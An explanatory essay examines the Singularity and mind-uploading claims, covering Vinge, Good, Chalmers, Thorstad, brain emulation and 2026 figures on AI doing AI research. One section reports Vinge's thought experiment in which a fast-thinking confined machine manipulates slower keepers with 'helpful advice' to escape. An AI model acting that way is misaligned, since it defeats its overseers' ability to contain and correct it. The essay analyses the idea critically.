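# The Singularity as a point of no return, and the claim that human minds could then be downloaded

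## What the claim says and the steps it needs

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and begin to drive progress themselves, so that older ways of predicting the future stop working. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the idea in 1983 and gave its best-known statement in a 1993 essay. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described a procedure for moving a human mind into a machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented both ideas to general readers as parts of one story, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts for 2029 and 2045. The popular claim is that machines will pass human intelligence at a point of no return and that people will then be able to download their minds into computers.

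"Downloading" is the older word, and most writers now say "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University, gives both as informal names for scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Reference works often include this under the Singularity. *Technological singularity* (Sheposh, 2024), an encyclopedia entry, lists computers that surpass human intelligence and the physical merger of biological and machine life as variations on one concept.

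### Two claims, either of which could hold alone

The popular sentence makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is about machines in general, that some system will out-think us and there will be no return from that. The second is about particular people, that the memories, habits and character in one person's head could carry on in a computer.

The claim about machines could be true without anyone being able to download a mind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers listed several ways engineers might reach human-level AI: write the program by hand, let a system learn, let a population of programs evolve, or emulate a brain neuron by neuron. Only the last involves copying a brain. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, and a successor could outdo every living scientist even if nobody could read a memory from a human brain.

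If downloading works, a perfect copy of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He doubts that brain emulation qualifies, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more accurate one. A world full of downloaded people might therefore contain no intelligence above human level. He allows that emulated researchers on fast hardware could speed up some other method. Downloading would then come before the Singularity and help cause it, whereas the popular claim puts the Singularity first.

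People usually expect the Singularity to make downloading possible because a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would also be better at neuroscience and microscopy, and so would solve whatever problems stand in the way of copying a brain. This is a reasonable argument about engineering. But it can't settle whether a computer can run a mind at all, or whether the copy would be the same person as the original, and if the answer to either question is no, better engineering wouldn't change it.

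### The machine claim before Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down. For example, the function 1/x has one at x = 0, where its value goes to infinity. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in the obituary *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology and how it changes people's lives. The trend seemed to point to an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

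In mathematics, an essential singularity is worse behaved than the singularity of 1/x at zero. Near an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often and approaches no limit, not even infinity. Read strictly, the phrase describes a future with no trend left to extend. But it may equally have been shop talk between two mathematicians, and Ulam doesn't quote von Neumann directly. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's late interest in automata and the nervous system, but doesn't connect that work to the singularity. The remark is about technology in general and doesn't mention thinking machines or copied minds.

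The statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines into the argument. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would need to invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought that its builders would have to understand the human brain better, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. However, he was looking for the general principles of brains, and his summary of the project does not include continuing one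 person's mind.

Chalmers separates three uses of "singularity" that have grown out of this. In the loose use, which is roughly the sense in Ulam's conversation, technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable results. The core use is Good's explosion. In the strict use, speed and intelligence go to infinity, an idea supported by a simple argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, which leaves the weaker conclusion that speed might climb to near the physical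 limit.

Good's explosion also depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could easily be false. If a 10 percent gain in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the starting point (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21), and there is no explosion.

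### Two meanings of "point of no return"

"Point of no return" can mean a point past which we cannot predict or one past which we cannot go back. These are different, since the price of wheat thirty years from now is unpredictable but may return to today's level, while burning the only copy of a manuscript has predictable results that nobody can undo. Vinge's 1993 essay uses both meanings within a few lines, describing a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and a point where "our old models must be discarded".

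The two meanings call for different evidence. Increasingly inaccurate forecasts would support unpredictability. Irreversibility would require evidence that people could no longer switch the machines off or manage without them. Good's docile machine might well be unpredictable while remaining under control.

### The six steps

Laid out in order, the popular claim needs all of the following:

1. Progress continues until machines exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work.
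2. After that, change is unpredictable or irreversible.
3. A mind, intuition included, is a process that a computer can run. (Intuition here means judgement that a person reaches quickly, without steps she can state.)
4. Some instrument can read from a brain the details that make one person's mind hers.
5. A computer can run those details faithfully.
6. The result is that person.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the claim about machines, and steps 3 to 6 make up the claim about downloading. The downloading claim needs all four of its steps to hold, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together a chance of about 41 percent.

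Step 3 usually rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, can compute anything that a physical system can compute. If a brain's activity is a physical computation, a computer can in principle carry it out too. Sandberg and Bostrom base the idea of brain emulation on this thesis, but add that it doesn't show the computation would be feasible on any machine people could build.

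The physicist Roger Penrose rejects step 3 because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces. As Chalmers points out, Penrose's view leaves room for engineers to build another kind of device that exploits the same processes. So step 1 could go ahead even if step 3, and therefore downloading into a computer, failed. The philosopher John Searle objects that even a successful emulation of a brain need not have a mind. Defenders of step 3 reply by appealing to substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of.

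### What a brain contains and what a map of it records

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when the input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a fibre. The fibre ends at a synapse, a junction where the neuron passes the signal to the next one, usually by releasing a chemical. The standard figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, re-examined the studies behind it and found support only for a range of 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, counts about 84 billion other cells and puts some 16 billion of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It also reports that counts for the cortex differ between individuals by 100 percent or more, so step 4 needs a scan of the person in question rather than a standard brain.

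A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories make one. They fix the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The method destroys the brain, and at the time of the report, complete maps at this resolution existed only for small animals.

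The finished map, or connectome, shows which neuron connects to which. Electron microscopy captures very little of the chemistry, such as which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors receive it, and how many ion channels (the pores that let electric charge through the cell membrane) a neuron has and where. These properties determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. The connectome is something like a wiring diagram that shows every wire but omits the values of most components. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Researchers can measure activity in a living brain before they slice it, but Zanichelli and colleagues call data sets that record both structure and function in the same individual exceptionally rare.

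Nobody yet knows how much of the missing detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom work from the hypothesis that someone could copy a brain using only a full inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, without understanding the brain as a whole. Even if they are right, which parts belong in the inventory is still an open question for experiment, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose candidates range from synapses to hormones and individual proteins.

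### Simulation and emulation

Step 5 depends on what "faithfully" means. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it reproduces the internal processes that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail.

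Sandberg and Bostrom, who drew the distinction between simulation and emulation, also state it formally. Suppose a system is in state x(t) at time t. An input I moves it to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own states X and rules F and G. The model simulates the system if, for the same inputs, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of O. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

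Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A large language model that has learned from someone's diary can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

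A model can count as an emulation without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for emulations, covering matters such as how completely the model includes the real connections and whether those connections can change with experience, and they treat accuracy as a separate measurement. Perfect accuracy is probably out of reach. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a circuit of only three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. They would accept errors smaller than the brain's own random noise. A model that good would do something the person might have done, but not always what she would have done.

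Even that doesn't establish step 6. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a mind emulation, which produces the experiences of some mind, from a person emulation, which emulates one particular mind, and their 2007 workshop set questions of identity aside. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thinks an upload would probably be conscious. To consider whether it would also be him, he imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. So having the same organisation, which is all that steps 3 to 5 can provide, doesn't guarantee being the same person. Chalmers leans toward thinking he would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate to try it.

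The automation of AI research tests steps 1 and 2, and the Go program AlphaGo tests the part of step 3 that concerns intuition. Samples of mouse and human brain tissue test step 4, and the mapped nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly test step 5 on a small scale. Software that imitates a person from their own words tests how far a simulation can get without steps 4 and 5. It also tests whether anyone should accept the result as step 6.

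## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge first worried about the Singularity as a problem for novelists. On a panel in 1982, it occurred to him that once anyone built a machine as intelligent as a person, people would soon stop being the creative force behind progress, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He first used the phrase "technological singularity" there. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* includes his recollection of the panel and a passage from his short piece in the magazine *Omni*, published in January 1983.

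In *Omni* in 1983, Vinge called the coming change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists call that centre the singularity, and the equations of general relativity stop working there. The horizon is the boundary around it that nothing crosses outward. Vinge compared the change to the centre rather than the horizon, so he was describing a limit on understanding. He added that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

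Ten years later NASA invited Vinge to speak. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), opens with the prediction that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after.

### Four routes and one hardware curve

Vinge describes four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, could do the same. The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and in comments he added in 2003, Vinge said the fourth does too, indirectly.

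Vinge's dates come mostly from a trend in hardware. He reports that participants at a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. Most accepted Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of 1,000. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, computers would close the first gap in about 20 years, around 2012, and the second in about 66, in the late 2050s. The date therefore depends heavily on how much a single neuron computes.

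The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising greater-than-human intelligence for thirty years, always at a date well in the future. Vinge therefore gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable.

In October 2026, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has a little over four years left. Nothing like what he described arrived before 2005. The thirty years in his abstract ended in March 2023, when no machine outperformed people across the board. A defender could point out that he promised only the "technological means" by then, and could argue that engineers already had those means in the methods of machine learning. But that defence works only if the superhuman machine he predicted appears fairly soon. The best evidence on whether 2030 is still a reasonable forecast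 is how much AI research AI systems can now do themselves.

Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence make his forecast harder to check. He thought intelligence amplification, his name for making people smarter with machines, was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He wrote that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If that pair counts as superhuman, superhuman intelligence arguably existed by 1993. Presumably he meant something more, but he gives no test for when people using a machine become a new kind of intelligence.

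Vinge proposed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, computer interfaces that people could carry around, and implants that would give stroke victims a link of 100 bits per second. He had hoped these projects would be a clearly safer way to reach the Singularity, but by the end of the essay he was sure only that they might give people more options. He warned that amplifying individuals' intelligence could create "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, whereas a machine built from scratch might be more benign.

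### Why he thinks nobody could see past it

Vinge's first argument for a point of no return concerns prediction. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks a machine that ran such trials much faster still would be as far removed from our past as we are from the lower animals. He admits that this analogy is all he can offer about what happens a month or two afterwards. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in an Elon University collection of predictions, he said without qualification that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

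That claim is stronger than the analogy supports. A novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but she can predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, someone might know what a superhuman machine was trying to achieve, and that it would probably succeed, without knowing how. Vinge himself makes several predictions about the world after the Singularity, including networks of extremely high bandwidth and plenty of work for machines of merely human intelligence. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, spent two weeks on an email list debating whether people could understand posthumans at all.

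Vinge also lists symptoms that should appear as the event approaches. Automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a smaller and smaller elite. Radical ideas become commonplace within months instead of decades. The final trigger surprises even the researchers, who thought they were "just tweaking some parameters". Most of these are weak evidence, because automation can take over higher-level jobs for decades and then stall.

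### Why he thinks nobody could stop it or take it back

Vinge's second argument, which doesn't depend on the first, is that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". He thinks advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them only ensures "someone else will get them first".

The only ban Vinge mentions comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, so he has no historical case of a prohibition failing. His reasoning also has a gap, because a machine that escapes its builder gives the builder no advantage. A government that believed Vinge would have a reason not to race, unless it thought it could control a machine its rivals couldn't. The argument is strongest if governments doubt the danger or each trusts its own engineers.

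Competition explains why the machines would arrive. Whether people could then reverse the step depends on whether they could control the machines. Vinge argues that they could not, disagreeing with Eric Drexler, the writer on nanotechnology, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. In three years, the masters would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about a minute and a half. Over a few years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

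The alternative is to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge expects that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. Unlike the prisoner example, this objection depends on competition. If one builder were far ahead of everyone else, or if rivals could check each other's machines, a safer but less capable machine might survive.

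Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", but he thinks that people might still choose the starting conditions. He compares the event to an avalanche, which small things can set off. In 2003 he added that whether people have this choice may depend on how fast the change happens. A "hard takeoff" would take a few hundred hours and leave almost no chance to plan, and he found an arms race between two nations the most frightening way for it to happen. A "soft takeoff" would take decades, perhaps more than a century, and allow careful experiment. Such a slow change would hardly happen at a single point, but people could still find afterwards that they were unable to reverse it.

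### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house is no cleverer than his masters, only faster. Vinge calls this weak superhumanity, and contrasts it with strong superhumanity, which would involve more than speeding up a mind equivalent to a human one. He explains the difference with a dog:

> Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?

Vinge thinks that running a dog's mind at very high speed wouldn't produce human insight, though it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. He adds that most speculation about superintelligence describes only the weak kind, a humanlike mind that runs faster. He thinks the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind, which surpasses human minds in more than speed.

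If a person were downloaded into a computer and the copy ran a thousand times faster, it would be weakly superhuman. It would do a year's work in under nine hours, but it might never have a thought that the original couldn't have had. Vinge's comparison with a sped-up dog mind may be misleading, however. A thousand years of human life produced a great deal of insight, because people write things down, build instruments and correct one another. They can also study minds and redesign them, which no dog has done. Weak superhumanity might therefore lead to the strong kind.

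### What he says about copying minds

None of the four routes involves reading a person's mind out of the brain and running it elsewhere. The list in Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* has no such route either. In the 1993 paper, Vinge cites Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes the procedure for moving a mind into a machine, but only for its hardware estimates.

Vinge comes closest to the idea of downloading minds when he describes strong superhumanity. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which are much slower than communication within a brain. He expects strongly superhuman beings to communicate at many different rates, some of them far higher. As communication between two minds approaches the speed of communication within each, it becomes unclear why they should count as two. He asks what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and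 when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. He speculates that an ethics for such beings might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

Vinge describes a world in which it might be hard to say where a person begins and ends, whereas the popular claim about downloading is that one person carries on as herself inside a machine.

Vinge does discuss immortality, in a passage where he supposes that people could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and could live as long as they could make the universe last. Even then, a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". So it would have to grow, and he doubts that once it had grown enough it would feel much kinship with the soul it started as. The later being would be everything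 the original was, "but so much vastly more". This is a difficulty for step 6, the claim that the result is the same person. Perfect copying wouldn't remove it, because it comes from living for thousands of years, in a computer or anywhere else.

### How he thought it could fail

Vinge also describes what would happen if the Singularity never came. The arguments of Roger Penrose or John Searle against thinking machines might be correct. Or the minority at the workshop might be right that neurons are far more powerful than generally believed, which could leave computers ten billion times weaker than the brain. In either case, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because machines would never be able to take over the increasingly complex work of designing better ones. The result would be very powerful hardware and a golden age, but also "an end of progress".

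Hardware didn't level off on that schedule. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a doubling every two years. That counts against the particular failure Vinge described. It has little bearing on Penrose's or Searle's arguments, because chips can keep improving whether or not a chip can have a mind.

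By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity, that engineers might get all the computing power they needed and still be unable to organise it into superhuman behaviour. He proposed a half-joking law that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount. He suggested watching how large software projects fared and whether anyone managed to apply ideas from biology to massively parallel computers. The second trend went well. Engineers now train the leading AI systems, which are networks loosely modelled on neurons, instead of writing them line by line, and this gets round part of the difficulty. In 2007 Vinge gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, and *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists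 it among his essays.

### Chalmers's premises

Vinge takes the idea of runaway machine intelligence from I. J. Good and hardly argues for it. He writes that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include creating still more intelligent beings, on a still shorter time scale. Chalmers's 2010 reconstruction lays out the steps from human-level AI to AI somewhat above human level, and then to a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Getting beyond human level requires an extendible method, and the much larger gains after that depend on the proportionality thesis about gains in design ability.

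If proportionality holds and each generation is 10 percent better than the last, a thousandfold gain takes about 73 generations. Those could take an afternoon or a century, so the argument also depends on the generations coming quickly.

Chalmers thinks 10 percent is, if anything, too cautious, since a small gain in intellectual capacity is likely to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. As evidence, he says that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designed nothing of importance.

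### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing, from the 1930s or 1940s, shows only that returns were high at one moment, at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The thesis has to hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He also complains that the example shifts from intelligence to design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did. The objection about timing is more damaging, because it would apply to any early success Chalmers might have chosen.

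Thorstad's main positive reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry added money and people while research productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, not from whoever is working on it.

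Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories won't all become thousands of times faster overnight. There are also physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.

He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Vinge's half-joking law describes the same pattern. Anyone who thinks intelligence has kept pace with hardware would have to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and explain what that means.

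Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raises a similar worry about measurement. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so "exponential growth in intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale. Walsh doesn't deny that machines will surpass people, but he doubts that there will be runaway growth in intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, reviews Walsh's six arguments and reaches similar conclusions, but thinks a singularity more likely than Walsh does.

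### The replies

Falling research productivity doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, because AI that does research would also increase the amount of research. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. In a simplified model, let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and let γ (gamma) be the number of times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles and more AI researchers can run on the same machines. One doubling of efficiency then leads to γ × r further doublings. If this product is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, and if it is below 1, the rounds shrink and progress levels off. Ideas can get harder to find in either case. The gains before progress levels off may still be large. For example, if the product is 0.8, efficiency doubles five times in total, a 32-fold improvement.

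The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought defend the hypothesis with a model of this general kind. In *Rebooting the singularity*, they argue that evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. They also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and say that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The evidence on r is imprecise, however. After a reader caught an error in a figure, Kirk-Giannini accepted a corrected 90 percent interval of 0.82 to 2.42 for one estimate, a range that includes both levelling off and explosion.

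The same reader questioned whether γ is really 1, meaning that twice the effective computing power gives twice the research. He argued that identical copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, whereas human researchers have different training and ideas and make progress by disagreeing. Kirk-Giannini answered with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava. He argued that a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates as the talent pool empties, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first, and the copies can retrain and learn different things. The reader agreed that a couple of Avas would roughly multiply the output, but expected diminishing returns from a whole company of them. Nobody has run such a company, so both are extrapolating from small teams.

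*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on these criticisms, takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

Even if Thorstad is right, parts of Vinge's argument still hold. His analogy of a prisoner confined to a house depends on a machine thinking faster than its keepers, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Competition between states could also push developers forward even if growth is slow. But slower growth would give people more time to understand and respond to the machines, and rivals more time to catch up.

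Thorstad also points out that slower AI progress makes brain preservation a worse bet for people who hope to be downloaded. Some companies already offer it, but the procedure is fatal to a living person. Anyone who chooses it before a natural death is betting that machines able to revive them will arrive before the company fails or its methods become obsolete.

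## AI systems doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that we had already passed the threshold, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said so repeatedly since January 2026.

### What Altman and Musk claim

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". Nothing that crosses an event horizon comes back, so this sounds like a claim that there is no return, but the rest of the essay is milder. He says people now use AI to do AI research faster, and he calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. He describes progress as an exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". He expects that in the 2030s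 people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and will find new things to do when whole classes of jobs disappear, as they did after the industrial revolution.

A smooth exponential has the same shape at every point, so it has no horizon, and nobody on the curve could say that they crossed a line in 2025 rather than 1995. Altman also predicts a good deal about life past the horizon, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction fails there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, calls the essay self-contradictory in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and objects that Altman never defines the term. In July 2026 Altman dropped the horizon metaphor and told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

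Musk's version is closer to the popular claim. In January 2026 he told another podcast that we had entered the Singularity, which he compared to an event horizon and called a point of no return, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026). He described it as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. But the same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of the year, or "no later than next year", according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). By his own definition, he had placed the Singularity in both the past and the future within a few weeks. By early February he was calling a social network for AI programs the beginning of the Singularity, according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026).

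Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 Musk predicted artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person across the board, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has been more careful, and speaks of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which quotes him, adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers.

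These declarations are weak evidence, since all three men run or founded companies that gain from the excitement. But they all point to the same mechanism, AI that speeds up AI research, which researchers can model and measure.

### When a feedback loop becomes a singularity

The model uses the same r as before, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. A is software efficiency, meaning how much work the software gets out of a fixed set of chips, and E is the total research effort so far. A grows in proportion to E^r, so doubling A requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it.

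If AI does all the research on that same set of chips, each doubling of A doubles the amount of research the chips do per day. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

Three values of r give very different results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | about 18 percent shorter | 4.8 years |
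| 1 | the same length | 10 years |
| 0.7 | about 35 percent longer | about 53 years |

With r = 1.4, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take about 5.6 years in total, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like 1/x at zero. Solomonoff's argument, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case where ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite.

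With r = 1, growth is exponential. The curve reaches enormous values, but it is finite on every date, so it has no singularity. Altman's "one smooth curve" fits this case. With r = 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The earlier calculation, in which progress levelled off after five doublings, counted only the gains set off by one initial improvement, whereas here the AI researchers keep working.

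Physical limits would stop growth in the first case long before it became infinite, and r might not stay constant. The model also assumes that AI does all the research and that software is the only constraint, but neither was true in 2026.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of the company's research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work.

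Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic compiled these figures from internal records, including messages on the chat service Slack, and calls the index a prototype, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the models partly graded themselves. A rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading, but the exact number is not very reliable.

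The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Suppose Claude's 26 percent stood for 26 percent of the time that research used to take, and that this part now took no time. If everything else went at its old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. Human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

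In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard AI speeding up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction. It suggests that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. If "substantially" means AL4, Anthropic's 26 percent in August was about half of that threshold. If it means AL3, the company was already well past it.

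### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself a target in October 2025, when Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

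By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the figure at the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. But agents rarely did high-level planning. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with them.

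More tellingly, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to the Ukrainian site irtafax, in *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. This is consistent with an intern that could finish tasks "including" some of several days, since a few long tasks would be enough to meet that description.

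Newer figures that OpenAI released in November showed that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of a finished model. OpenAI commented that "humans are still central to AI development". The September and November figures should not be read as a trend, because the September figure measures success on longer tasks.

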